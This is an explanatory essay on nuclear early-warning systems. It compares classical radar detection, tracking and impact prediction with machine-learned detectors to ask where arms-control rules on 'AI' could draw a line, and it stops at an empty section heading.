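# The Line Between Legacy Automation and Machine Learning in Nuclear Early Warning

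## What a warning system decides, and why a line is needed

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to national leaders. The United States completed its first radar network against long-range missiles in 1961 and began launching infrared warning satellites in the 1970s. The Soviet Union followed with its own system in the early 1970s. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes everything that informs, makes, sends and carries out decisions on nuclear weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the American NC3 system, including ground stations, radio links and airborne command posts.

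Computers in these systems have long detected and tracked missiles automatically, using rules that engineers wrote from the physics of rockets and the statistics of noise. This can be called legacy automation. Contractors have begun to develop versions that use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from example data. The Pentagon is replacing many elements of its NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and each replacement is a chance to choose between the two kinds of software. Diplomats and researchers are also discussing rules on "AI" in nuclear systems. Any such rule has to state which software it covers, and there is no settled answer for early warning.

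### One launch, from silo to president

An intercontinental missile launched from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach a target in the United States. Most published figures on what happens in those minutes describe the American system, and they are estimates because they come largely from outside analysts and former officers.

The first sign of a launch comes from a satellite, whose infrared sensor registers the heat of the rocket's exhaust. The sensor also registers other bright things. A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in redacted form in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, lists aurora, solar glare and interference. Software therefore compares the data with a preset threshold and raises an alert when the data exceed it. This step is detection, the decision that a sensor signal is more than noise. In *Reducing the Risk of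 Nuclear War* (2016), the Union of Concerned Scientists allows up to three minutes for it, which leaves 27 minutes.

Setting the threshold means trading missed launches against false alarms. A lower threshold lets through fainter launches but also more glare, which raises the false alarm rate, or how often a detector reports a target when there is none. According to the instruction, commanders can adjust the balance, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". They adjust it differently for different threats. Hayes explains that for short-range missiles in a regional war, they want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, a doctrine called "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, they want a report with as little ambiguity as possible.

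After its engines burn out, the missile coasts through space, where ground radars pick it up. A radar has its own detection step, because what looks like an echo can be noise. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, calculated the timing for a range of attacks and found that in most of them the United States would have evidence from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Waiting for evidence from two types of sensor that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology. The reasoning is that sunlight on a cloud may produce a false infrared signal but will not produce a radar echo on a missile's path.

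Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the American warning system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In the mid-1980s, Richard Cammarota, a US Air Force officer, described the same practice in Air & Space Forces Magazine, but with an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source, so it is a little unclear how strict the practice is.

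The radar returns a series of separate echoes. Tracking software works out which of them come from the same object and joins them into one path. Classification software then decides what kind of object it is, such as a missile, a satellite or debris. These radars see satellites every day and also do space surveillance as a secondary job. The Strategic Command instruction counts sorting launches from known satellites as part of "detection", whereas an engineer would usually call it classification. A rule that mentioned only "detection" could therefore cover different software depending on who read it.

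The computer then predicts the impact. Once the engines are off, almost only gravity shapes the missile's path, so the computer can extend that path to the ground and calculate where and when the missile will land. Cammarota's article describes radars that already sent such predictions in the 1980s, along with the type of object and the launch time. Under the instruction, any missile that could endanger North America or the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast counts as a threat. Software does this work while the radar is still following the object, so a little over 20 minutes remain.

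Up to this point, the sorting has been almost entirely automatic. People make the attack assessment, which is the judgement of whether the tracked objects amount to an attack, who launched it and what it targets. Duty crews compare the satellite and radar reports, and the operator at a radar site may state how confident they are in the site's report. According to Blair (2018), *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the crews have three minutes from the first reports to reach a preliminary assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists says they have three or four. In two past false alarms, crews reportedly took eight minutes to sort out confusing data, and their superiors relieved them of duty for the delay.

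The warning then goes to command centres such as the one in the Pentagon. Senior officers confer and brief the president, for a minute at most by the Union of Concerned Scientists' reckoning and for as little as 30 seconds in some situations by Blair's. What is left for the decision is a matter of dispute:

| Source | Time for the president |
|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists | at most 12 minutes, probably much less |
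| Congressional Research Service (2024) | less than 10 minutes |
| Blair | 6 minutes or less in some high-threat situations |

Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that a president would have two to three minutes at best to weigh options, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is real and to get the missiles out of their silos. Estimates differ partly because authors count different things. Even the longest estimate leaves a president no time to examine how the warning software reached its result.

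Other routes are shorter. Blair gives 15 minutes for a missile launched from a submarine close to its target. Podvig estimated that two kinds of sensor would confirm an American attack on Russia 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10, because Russia's radars are closer to the targets they protect.

These deadlines all follow from the American and Russian policy of keeping the option to launch their own missiles before incoming ones land. A government that had decided to retaliate only after an impact would still want warning, but it would not need a verdict within ten minutes.

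### Rules that people write and rules that come from examples

A speed camera follows a written rule. It times a car between two marks on the road, divides the distance by the time, and photographs the car if the result is above the limit. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the camera will do at any given speed, and an engineer can change the rule with one edit.

A spam filter usually follows a fitted rule, which is derived from examples instead of written by hand. Developers collect thousands of messages that users have marked as junk or as wanted, and a program adjusts a long list of numbers, for instance one weight per word, until the total score separates the two groups as well as it can. That list of numbers is the rule. The developers choose only its general form and the examples.

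The same contrast can arise within a single warning task. To tell a ballistic missile from a satellite, an engineer can write a rule that computes the object's path and treats the object as a missile if that path meets the Earth's surface. Alternatively, a developer can give a program many labelled tracks and let it find the combination of features that best separates missiles from everything else. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing software of this second kind for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses features such as speed, shape and altitude to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile, and is intended to reduce false tracks. Such software is a learned component, meaning a part whose decision rule comes from machine learning.

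In a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh describes rule-based systems as predictable and transparent, because their operation follows directly from the rules developers set. But they need constant updating to cope with new situations. Learned systems can pick up patterns that nobody would know how to write down, though their performance depends on the examples they are trained on. If real conditions differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift, the system may give a wrong answer with no outward sign of trouble. Early warning seems especially vulnerable to this because developers have recordings of test flights and space launches, but none of a large nuclear attack.

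The line between legacy automation and machine learning is less clear than the spam filter example suggests. An engineer who writes "raise an alert above this threshold" may well have chosen the threshold by looking at recorded noise, which is already a simple way of fitting a rule to data.

### Why the word "AI" needs an edge

The pledges nuclear-armed states have made so far are mostly to leave the launch decision to a human. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) argue that discussion should go beyond the "human in the loop" and produce guidelines on how far and in what way states bring AI into nuclear systems. A UN resolution of December 2025 also addresses nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a whole. An upstream norm is a rule on the systems that inform a nuclear decision, rather than on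 the launch decision itself.

The case for a line is that even a president who keeps full control of the launch order acts on a picture that software has assembled. Crews can question an alert, but they have little chance to question what the software has discarded. If a real launch stays below the threshold, or the classifier labels a missile as a satellite, the crews may receive no report at all.

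An upstream norm on "AI" is difficult to apply because the systems it covers are full of automation, and experts disagree on how much of that automation counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, state that missile early-warning systems rely on "rule-based AI". They take the sentence almost word for word from Chernavskikh, whom they cite, and place it in a paragraph on traditional machine learning, which they define as algorithms that learn from data. A reader could therefore conclude that existing warning systems learned their rules from examples.

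Mennesson and Harjani (2026) use "AI" in the opposite way in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. In the NC3 context, they reserve the term for systems trained on large datasets and explicitly exclude those that run on pre-programmed rules.

Suppose a treaty required states to keep AI out of missile warning. Under Mishra and Reiner's usage of "AI", the United States and Russia would have to switch off their threshold alerts and probably their automated impact predictions. No crew could calculate those predictions by hand in the time available, so neither government would sign. Under Mennesson and Harjani's usage, the existing software could stay, but a learned classifier would have to be removed if its training set counted as large. Mennesson and Harjani point out that training data for NC3 are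 limited, so a classifier fitted to a few hundred recorded launches might fall outside their definition even though it is the sort of component that worries them.

Other papers take a middle position. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) accepts that NC3 already uses techniques that count as AI, and attributes the new problem to deep learning, the many-layered form of machine learning behind most recent advances. Agahi avoids the dispute by calling today's warning systems "semi-automated" and reserving "AI" for what may come. The first approach would suit a rule that defines AI broadly and sets stricter duties for some techniques. Agahi's wording would suit a rule that applies only to machine learning.

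Podvig argued in 2006 that operators' beliefs about a warning system can matter more than how well it works. He reasoned that the American system probably produces fewer serious false alarms than the Russian one, but that its reputation makes people more likely to believe a false alarm, so the overall chance of a mistaken launch might be higher. He expected any upgrade to raise confidence, perhaps further than performance justified, and he recommended taking warning systems out of the launch decision altogether. If states did that, the definition of AI would matter much less. As long as they keep the option of launching on warning, the software in the chain matters, and so does whether an engineer can trace an error to a written rule or the error lies somewhere in thousands of fitted numbers.

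Several kinds of evidence bear on where to draw the line. Detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, can show whether rules written by people and rules fitted to data differ in kind or only in degree, but not what governments would accept. Records of deployed radars and satellites give an idea of how much a broad definition would ban, though secrecy leaves gaps and the records are far fuller for the United States than for any other country. Inquiries into false alarms show how legacy automation failed and how people caught the failures, but the best-documented cases predate machine learning in these systems. Controlled tests can measure how learned detectors handle unfamiliar data and how far operators trust them, but in conditions much calmer than a nuclear crisis. Laws from other fields contain wording that drafters have already had to defend. Diplomatic texts and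 votes indicate what states will accept in public, which may be quite different from what they do in their own command centres.

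## What detection theory shows about the border

Choosing a threshold from recorded noise may make legacy automation a mild form of machine learning, depending on how the two kinds of detector work. Governments keep the code in their warning radars secret, but radar engineers have published the underlying methods for decades, and the textbook versions are probably similar to what the radars run.

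### How a classical radar sets its threshold

A radar sends out a pulse and sorts the returning signal into cells, each covering a short stretch of distance in one direction. For each cell, a computer decides whether the measured power is noise alone or noise plus an echo from a target. The standard method comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics. The computer divides the probability of the measurement with a target present by its probability with noise alone, and reports a detection if this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. According to the lemma, as given in the tutorial *Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2026), no other rule with the same false alarm rate detects more targets.

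An engineer who applies the lemma therefore fixes the tolerable false alarm rate first, and the threshold follows from it. Minimising the total harm from errors instead would require the probability that a target is there and a figure for the harm done by each kind of error. *Neyman Pearson Detector for Multiple Ambient Backscatter Zero-Energy-Devices Beacons using Near-Perfect Code* (2025), which deals with small wireless devices, adopts Neyman-Pearson detection because that approach does not need those figures. They are even harder to obtain for nuclear warning. Nobody can state the probability that an attack is under way at a given moment, and nobody has a credible figure for the harm that a false report would do.

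Applying the lemma still requires a description of the noise. In the simplest standard model, the power in a noise-only cell follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it exceeds t times its own average is e^(-t). For a false alarm rate of one in a million, t is 13.8. An engineer who knew the average noise exactly could write a fixed threshold into the software. But noise varies with time and direction. If the average doubles, the old threshold is only 6.9 times the new average, and the false alarm rate rises to one in a thousand.

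Radar engineers in the 1960s dealt with this by having the radar measure its own noise. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, traces the approach to a 1968 paper by Finn and Johnson. They accepted a slightly weaker detector in exchange for a false alarm rate that stays the same when the noise level changes, a property called constant false alarm rate (CFAR). The basic version, cell averaging, works through the cells one at a time:

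1. The computer takes the power in one cell, the cell under test.
2. It skips the cells on either side, because a strong echo can spill into them.
3. It averages the power in N cells a little further out, as a local sample of the noise.
4. It multiplies the average by a fixed number and reports a detection if the power in the cell under test is higher.
5. It moves one cell along and starts again.

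The fixed number is N(P^(-1/N) − 1), where P is the false alarm rate the engineer wants. To derive it, let the threshold be τ times the sum of the N neighbours. Given that sum, the chance that pure noise in the tested cell exceeds the threshold is e^(-τ × sum / m), where m is the average noise power. Each neighbour contributes one factor to this exponential, and averaging that factor over the neighbour's possible noise values gives 1/(1 + τ). The neighbours are independent, so the N factors multiply to (1 + τ)^(-N). This result doesn't depend on m, so the false alarm rate stays constant when the noise level changes. Setting (1 + τ)^(-N) equal to P gives τ = P^(-1/N) − 1. The software uses the average of the neighbours instead of their sum, so the fixed number is N times τ.

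With 16 neighbours and a false alarm rate of one in a million, the threshold multiplier is 16 × (1,000,000^(1/16) − 1) = 21.9. A cell therefore triggers a detection if its power is more than 21.9 times the average of its neighbours. With perfectly known noise, 13.8 would be enough. The extra margin is needed because the noise is estimated from only 16 samples, and with 32 neighbours the multiplier falls to 17.3. For an echo that averages 100 times the noise power, Weinberg's formulas give an 81% chance of detection per look with 16 neighbours, against 87% with known noise.

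These results hold only if the noise model is accurate. Radars also receive clutter, unwanted echoes from the sea, the ground or the weather, which can change abruptly from one cell to the next. Weinberg simulated a window sliding from weak clutter into strong clutter, and the false alarm rate jumped above its design value when the tested cell crossed the boundary. If half the neighbours in the 16-neighbour detector lie in clutter ten times weaker than the clutter around the tested cell, the same algebra gives about 360 false alarms per million tests instead of one.

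A second target nearby makes the detector more likely to miss the first. If an equally strong echo falls among the 16 neighbours, it raises their average, and the chance of detecting the first target drops from 81% to 34%. That would matter in an attack with many missiles close together. Engineers can partly correct the problem by ranking the neighbours and using, say, the second-highest value instead of the average. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025) raises the broader objection that the usual formulas fix the false alarm rate on average over many possible surroundings, and the rate in one particular place may be quite different.

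### From a million tests to one track

Even at a false alarm rate of one in a million, a radar that tests one million cells a second produces an average of one false detection a second, or 86,400 a day. To reduce that to one a day with the same 16 neighbours, an engineer would have to set the false alarm rate at about one in 86 billion, which requires a multiplier of 61. The echo from the earlier example would then trigger a detection only 55% of the time.

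Engineers reduce false alarms by requiring repeated detections. Suppose the radar scans one million cells once a second, and the software passes on a target only if the same cell triggers in at least three of five consecutive scans. There are ten ways to pick three scans out of five, so the probability that noise alone meets the requirement is 10 × (10^-6)^3, or 10^-17, per cell. Across one million cells, that is one false report in roughly 3,000 years.

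The real figure would be much worse, because a missile moves between scans and the software has to accept later detections from the surrounding area. If it accepts each later detection in any of 100 cells, noise produces a false report roughly every four months. The three-in-five test also changes which targets the radar misses. A target detected in 80% of scans passes 94% of the time, but one detected in 30% of scans passes only 16% of the time.

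These figures assume that errors in different scans are independent. Random noise is mostly independent from scan to scan, but a satellite or a persistent reflection will show up in all five scans, so repeating the test does not remove it.

The tracker joins the moving detections into one path, and the standard tool for this is the Kalman filter. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960 in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. According to Papers We Love's *Data Fusion* (2016), engineers first used it to estimate trajectories in NASA's Apollo programme. The filter keeps a running estimate of an object's position and velocity, with the uncertainty of each, and repeats three steps: predict, compare and correct.

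Suppose the current estimate puts an object 1,000 km away and approaching at 6 km per second. The filter predicts that one second later it will be at 994 km, with an uncertainty of 1 km. It then compares this with the radar's next measurement, 995 km, which has an uncertainty of 0.5 km, and corrects the prediction by a share of the difference. The share is the variance of the prediction (its squared uncertainty) divided by the sum of both variances, 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 994.8 km. If the radar's uncertainty were 2 km, the share would be only 0.2. The filter updates the velocity in the same way. Kalman derived these shares from an equation for the expected error, so nobody has to find them by trial and error.

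The comparison also helps match echoes to objects. An echo 10 km from the prediction would be about nine standard deviations away, so the software would normally treat it as something else.

The software also uses the filter's latest position and velocity to predict the impact point, stepping them forward under gravity until the path meets the ground. Errors grow along the way, so a speed error of 10 metres per second adds up to 12 km over 20 minutes, even before gravity pulls the true and predicted paths further apart. The prediction is therefore an area, which shrinks as measurements come in. Nothing in the calculation comes from examples of past missiles, but engineers have to supply figures for the radar's errors, which they would naturally get from recorded data.

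### How a learned detector works

A learned detector can start from the same measurements. For example, a small neural network could take 17 inputs, the power in the tested cell and in each of its 16 neighbours. Each of the eight units in its middle layer multiplies every input by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A final unit computes the same kind of weighted sum from the eight outputs and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The network has 153 adjustable weights and constants.

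The weights start out random, so the scores are meaningless at first. Developers feed in thousands of examples with known answers, some of noise alone and some of noise plus an echo. For each example, the training program measures how far the score is from the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes through the examples, the weights settle. The examples can be recordings, but *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) also describes generating them from the same physical model that a classical designer would use.

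The score becomes a decision only when the developers add a threshold. *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching* (2026) uses 10,000 examples for training, another 10,000 for validation, to set the threshold, and 5,000 for the final test. A false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold that 100 of 10,000 noise-only validation scores exceed. *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* (2026) follows the same procedure with clutter-only data. A classifier that sorts tracks into missiles, satellites and debris works similarly, computing one score for each class from inputs such as speed and altitude.

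### Which guarantee the learned detector loses

An engineer can calculate the false alarm rate of cell averaging from a stated noise model before the radar has recorded anything, but can only estimate the network's rate from the validation sample. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each and, in each set, placed the threshold so that at most 5% of the noise examples exceeded it. The true false alarm rate was above 5% in about half the cases, because a sample can by chance contain too few high-scoring noise examples.

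Their remedy is to set the threshold higher, by an amount that depends on the sample size. This requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) noise examples that the developers did not use in training, where α is the target false alarm rate and δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher. With both at 5%, 59 examples are enough. For a rate of one in a million at the same 5% risk, the minimum is about three million, and the lowest rate that 10,000 examples can support is three in ten thousand. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package that extends the method to several ranked classes, has the same minimum whatever form the score takes.

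A radar that makes a million tests a second can collect three million noise measurements in three seconds. It is harder to ensure that the noise in the sample resembles the noise in use. Tong and colleagues assume that all examples of a class are independent and come from one distribution. Conformal prediction, a related technique, gives error guarantees for any trained model, but *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) states a similar condition. The calibration data and the data in use must be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Three seconds of noise from a calm night would not meet that condition during a solar storm, let alone in the first minutes of a war. Calibrating for missed attacks is harder still, since nobody has a sample of real attacks.

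Classical detectors also fail in unfamiliar noise, as the clutter example shows, so the difference is easy to overstate. But an engineer can work out from the noise model which conditions will break the classical guarantee, whereas with a sample she has to guess which conditions it left out. Engineers also check derived rates against simulations. *One-Bit Coherent Distributed Radar Detection in Clutter via Velocity-Plane Search* (2026) reports 20 million noise-only runs at a threshold calculated to give one false alarm in 100,000. The runs produced 150 false alarms, compared with the 200 expected.

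Learned detectors also tend not to keep a constant false alarm rate. Diskin and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data and a weak signal, the score of the ideal trained detector approaches the classical score plus a term that depends on unknown conditions such as the noise level. The same threshold therefore produces different false alarm rates in different surroundings. In their experiments, an ordinary network was accurate, but its false alarm rate was far from constant. They mostly fixed this by adding a training penalty for any change in the score's distribution when the noise changed. They also proved that, under somewhat stricter conditions, the best detector with a constant false alarm rate is equivalent to the classical one. They concede that very low false alarm rates, the ones that matter in early warning, remain difficult.

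A detector that uses machine learning can still have a provable false alarm rate. In *A k-nearest neighbors approach to the design of radar detectors*, Coluccia, Fascista and Ricci (2019) built a detector that stores labelled examples and classifies each new measurement by the labels of the closest ones. When they gave it two or more standard radar statistics instead of raw signals, they could derive its false alarm rate and prove that it was constant. They describe such derivations as generally very difficult for machine learning, and they chose this method partly for its simplicity.

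### One line of code with two possible origins

The border is hardest to see in small examples. Suppose a measurement x follows a Gaussian (bell curve) with variance 1, and its average is 0 when there is only noise and 2 when there is a target. An engineer can find the optimal rule on paper. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2, which simplifies to 2x − 2. If targets and noise are equally common, and missed targets and false alarms are equally bad, the rule is to report a target when 2x − 2 is above zero, which means x is above 1.

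A developer who knew none of this could use logistic regression, one of the simplest methods of machine learning. It fits a weight and a constant to labelled examples so that weight × x + constant gives the logarithm of the odds that a target is present. With equal numbers of each class and enough data, the weight approaches 2 and the constant −2. With 1,000 examples, the weight typically lands between about 1.9 and 2.1. A developer who rounds it will ship the same line of code as the engineer, so an inspector who had only the software could not tell which of them wrote it.

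The mix of examples in a training set can shift the boundary unnoticed. With the same pair of classes, if two thirds of the examples are targets, the fitted constant changes and the boundary moves from 1 to 0.6534. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) reports that 25.7% of noise measurements then trigger a false alarm. The Neyman-Pearson approach sets a threshold of 1.65 for a 5% false alarm rate, and this threshold does not move because it depends only on the noise. A developer can also use it with the fitted score, so the approach is not specific to legacy automation or machine learning.

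Cell averaging is itself a very small neural network. With 16 neighbours, it reports a detection when the tested cell minus 1.371 times the sum of its neighbours is above zero, which makes it a single unit with 17 weights and a constant of zero. Because the constant is zero, multiplying all the inputs by the same factor never changes the decision. Nothing in particular makes training arrive at exactly zero. If a fitted constant raised the threshold by five times the noise level of a quiet night, the false alarm rate would be nearly 150 times higher in very heavy noise than on that night.

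*CFAR Feature Plane* (Coluccia, Fascista and Ricci, 2019) takes the comparison much further by redrawing a family of classical radar detectors as layers of a learning machine. The early layers compress the data in a way that guarantees a constant false alarm rate, and the final layer draws a boundary between noise and targets. This structure is the same whether an engineer derives the boundary from theory or a program fits it to examples.

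Some recent research designs combine classical detection methods with machine learning. Chen, Sato and Peng (2026), in *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection*, keep the CFAR procedure but use a trained network for the averaging step, which in their matrix version otherwise needs a slow numerical search. They trained the network only on simulated clutter and set the threshold by simulating noise. *A Novel Radar Constant False Alarm Rate Detection Algorithm* (2025) also uses a neural network but still sets the threshold with a formula. In *DopplerGLRTNet for Radar Off-Grid Detection* (2026), a network estimates the target's speed and a likelihood-ratio test makes the decision. All three designs contain a learned component, but it would be odd to group them with a network that goes directly from raw signal to verdict.

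### Four popular ways to draw the line

Each of the four properties that people often use to define "AI" software either covers classical methods that nobody means to include or leaves out learned ones.

Whether the software uses data is the weakest of the four tests, because every detector uses data when it runs. Cell averaging estimates the noise from neighbouring cells, which radar engineers call "training cells". *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) uses that term for its 56 cells. The Kalman filter revises its estimate with each measurement. Narrowing the test to data from before deployment helps a good deal, since the multiplier of 21.9 isn't derived from recorded data. But a fixed threshold that an engineer read off a chart of last winter's noise would still count as machine learning, and so, probably, would the error figures in many Kalman filters.

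Defining machine learning as probabilistic software would include the core of legacy automation and exclude some learned components. The Neyman-Pearson lemma is about probabilities, the CFAR multiplier comes from a probability distribution, and the Kalman filter updates an estimate of its own uncertainty at each step. The nearest-neighbour detector, however, counts votes, and many trained classifiers produce a raw score that nobody has calibrated as a probability.

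A ban on software that adapts in operation could remove a design from 1968 and leave a new neural network in place, even though adaptation sounds closer to what worries people. A cell-averaging radar sets a new threshold for every cell, and a Kalman filter can change the weight it gives to new measurements as its uncertainty shrinks. Some traditional systems also adjust the detection threshold according to what the tracker has found, as *Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* (2025) describes. A neural network's weights, however, usually stay fixed after training.

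**Opacity** is the most promising of the four, and researchers on nuclear risk rely on it. The summary of SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) gives opaque algorithms as a reason why machine learning is unpredictable. In the same volume, Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, contrast rules that a developer lays out and scrutinises with learned behaviour that, in many current approaches, nobody can scrutinise to the same degree. Cell averaging is easy to scrutinise, and the 153-number network probably isn't. But the logistic regression rule, 2x − 2, is learned and completely readable. A classical detector can also be hard to follow when its score comes from a long numerical search instead of a formula. Opacity is also a matter of degree and depends on the reader, so an old tracker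 with hundreds of hand-set constants may be opaque to everyone who now maintains it if its programmers have retired.

### The differences that remain

Four differences do survive, and they are easier to see across particular methods than in the abstract:

| Method | Who chose the features | Numbers fitted to examples | Can an engineer derive the error rate? | Can a person read the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
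| Cell averaging, 16 neighbours | Engineers | None | Yes, under the noise model | Yes |
| Logistic regression on x | Engineers | 2 | Yes, if the Gaussian model is right | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours on radar statistics | Engineers | None, but it stores all the examples | Yes, under the noise model | Partly |
| Small neural network on 17 cells | Partly the training process | 153 | Generally not, only estimate it from a sample | Hardly |

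Features are the quantities a rule uses. In the Kalman filter they are position and velocity, because the laws of motion are written in those terms. A network's middle layer learns its own combinations of the inputs, and these can reflect accidents of the training set, such as a quirk of the one test range where most of the recordings were made. Choosing features by hand avoids many such accidents, but engineers can choose badly or leave out information that a network would have found.

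The count of fitted numbers is the easiest of the four to check, provided the inspector can see how the developers built the software and not just the finished code. A rule with more fitted numbers can generally match more peculiarities of its examples, and it needs more examples to estimate those numbers well. But the count is a crude measure. The nearest-neighbour detector fits no weights, yet its behaviour depends on every example in its memory. Chen and colleagues trained many weights on only simulated clutter, so their examples came from equations that someone had written down.

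For a warning system, what matters most is whether an engineer can derive the error rate. A derived rate comes with a list of assumptions that reviewers can dispute and test one by one. An estimated rate can be just as accurate in familiar conditions, and a learned detector may well miss fewer targets there, but the size of that advantage and how much of it remains on unfamiliar data must be measured. In *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026), for instance, the same network design performed better or worse than cell averaging depending on its training data.

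Being able to read the rule matters most after an error. If a cell-averaging detector reports a false target, an engineer can recompute the threshold for that cell, find the neighbouring cells that distorted it and change the rule. With a neural network, she can rerun the input and get the same wrong score, but tracing that score to a cause among the weights is much harder. The usual repair is to add examples and retrain, which may change the score for every other input, including those the old version handled correctly. She would then have to repeat the validation before anyone could rely on the new version.

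## What deployed warning systems automate

Work on automatic detection began before missile warning. In the early 1950s the United States feared Soviet bombers crossing the Arctic, and a 1952 summer study at MIT recommended a line of radars from north-western Alaska to Baffin Island before anyone had designed the radar. Naka and Ward (2000) subtitle their history of the project, *Distant Early Warning Line Radars*, "The Quest for Automatic Signal Detection". When missiles became the main worry, planners wanted computers to do much more than detect.

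### Impact prediction from 1961

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had three radar sites, at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. The US Air Force first proposed such a network in June 1955, according to Ray's official study, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. It wanted computers that would calculate each missile's flight path and predict its point of impact to within 300 miles. A circle of that radius around New York includes Boston and Washington. A speed error of about 400 metres per second over 20 minutes would stay within that margin, so the planners could accept fairly crude measurements. They dropped the idea because of its cost, then revived it within weeks of the first Sputnik launch in October 1957.

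At Thule and Clear, each search radar sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A rising missile crossed the lower fan and then the upper one, and each crossing gave a position and a time. Two positions and the time between them are enough to calculate a path under gravity and its impact point. Planners also wanted a steerable dish that followed one object at a time, to reduce false alarms and refine estimates of the impact area. Thule had no such dish until July 1961, so its first predictions must have come from the fans alone.

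The Air Force declared Thule "manually operable" on 31 December 1960 and "automatically operable" on 30 January 1961. Clear became fully operational at the end of 1961, and Fylingdales began running in automatic mode in January 1964. The American radar network for detecting long-range missiles therefore ran without automatic processing for about a month.

The sites sent their data to Colorado Springs, the headquarters of the joint American and Canadian command now called the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). A display there showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, a five-minute summary of the threat and the current alarm level. Computers normally received, processed and displayed this information automatically, but crews could display the missile data by hand as a backup. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles,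 and the Pentagon received the same information almost simultaneously.

The alarm level is the hardest item on that list to categorize because it comes close to attack assessment. In October 1960 a moonrise set off the highest level, so a machine apparently assigned the levels and people then decided whether to believe them. Engineers soon added a filter that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, and in July 1961 they added another that stopped satellites from raising alarms. These filters perform a very simple form of classification.

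Ray reports what the computers produced but not the rules they followed, so his history does not show whether engineers calculated the thresholds from a noise model or set them using recorded echoes. A strict definition of machine learning would depend on that distinction.

### Infrared satellites and their recorded signatures

The United States launched 12 experimental warning satellites with four types of sensor between 1960 and 1966, under the Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS) programme. The National Security Archive (2013) uses declassified documents to trace an early worry that radiation from the Earth and its clouds would hide a rocket's heat. The operational satellites grew out of this work. The U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Defense Support Program (DSP) Satellites* dates the first launch to 6 November 1970, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Support Program* puts the start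 of service at about 1972.

In the early years, the satellites sent their data to ground stations near Woomera in Australia and at Buckley in Colorado, where pairs of IBM mainframes processed the data. Later satellites did more of the processing on board, partly to remove clutter, and the last version could carry 6,000 infrared detectors. A rule that covered only the ground computers would miss any filtering already done on the satellite.

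The most useful public description of the satellites' decision rule is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on a Senate investigation. The system compared the infrared signature of each event with signatures it had previously observed from Soviet missiles. This rule is hard to classify as either legacy automation or machine learning. If engineers studied the recordings and wrote the description of each missile type themselves, it was legacy automation. If a program fitted the descriptions to the recordings, the United States was relying on a learned component more than 40 years ago. Hart and Goldwater don't say which it was. In either case the rule depended on examples, so a treaty that defined AI as software "derived from recorded data" would at least raise the question of whether it covered satellites from the 1970s.

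The Space Based Infrared System now works alongside the older satellites of the Defense Support Program, which it succeeds. Since 2016, a single control station at Buckley has run the older satellites. According to Hayes's description of the 2011 Strategic Command instruction, the control station for both types of satellite combines their data into event reports. Software also calculates, in real time, the faintest missile the satellites could detect in each region.

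The same station supplies two warning networks. One warns national leaders of an attack on North America, and the other warns troops abroad of shorter-range missiles. Under the instruction, the troops' network is "not part of" the strategic system, although the two share components. That wording could matter a great deal to an upstream norm, because a government could develop a learned classifier for battlefield warning, where it accepts more false reports anyway, and truthfully deny that the classifier belonged to nuclear early warning. If it later fed the classifier's output into the strategic network, it would have added a learned component there without starting a nuclear programme to do so.

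### Phased-array radars

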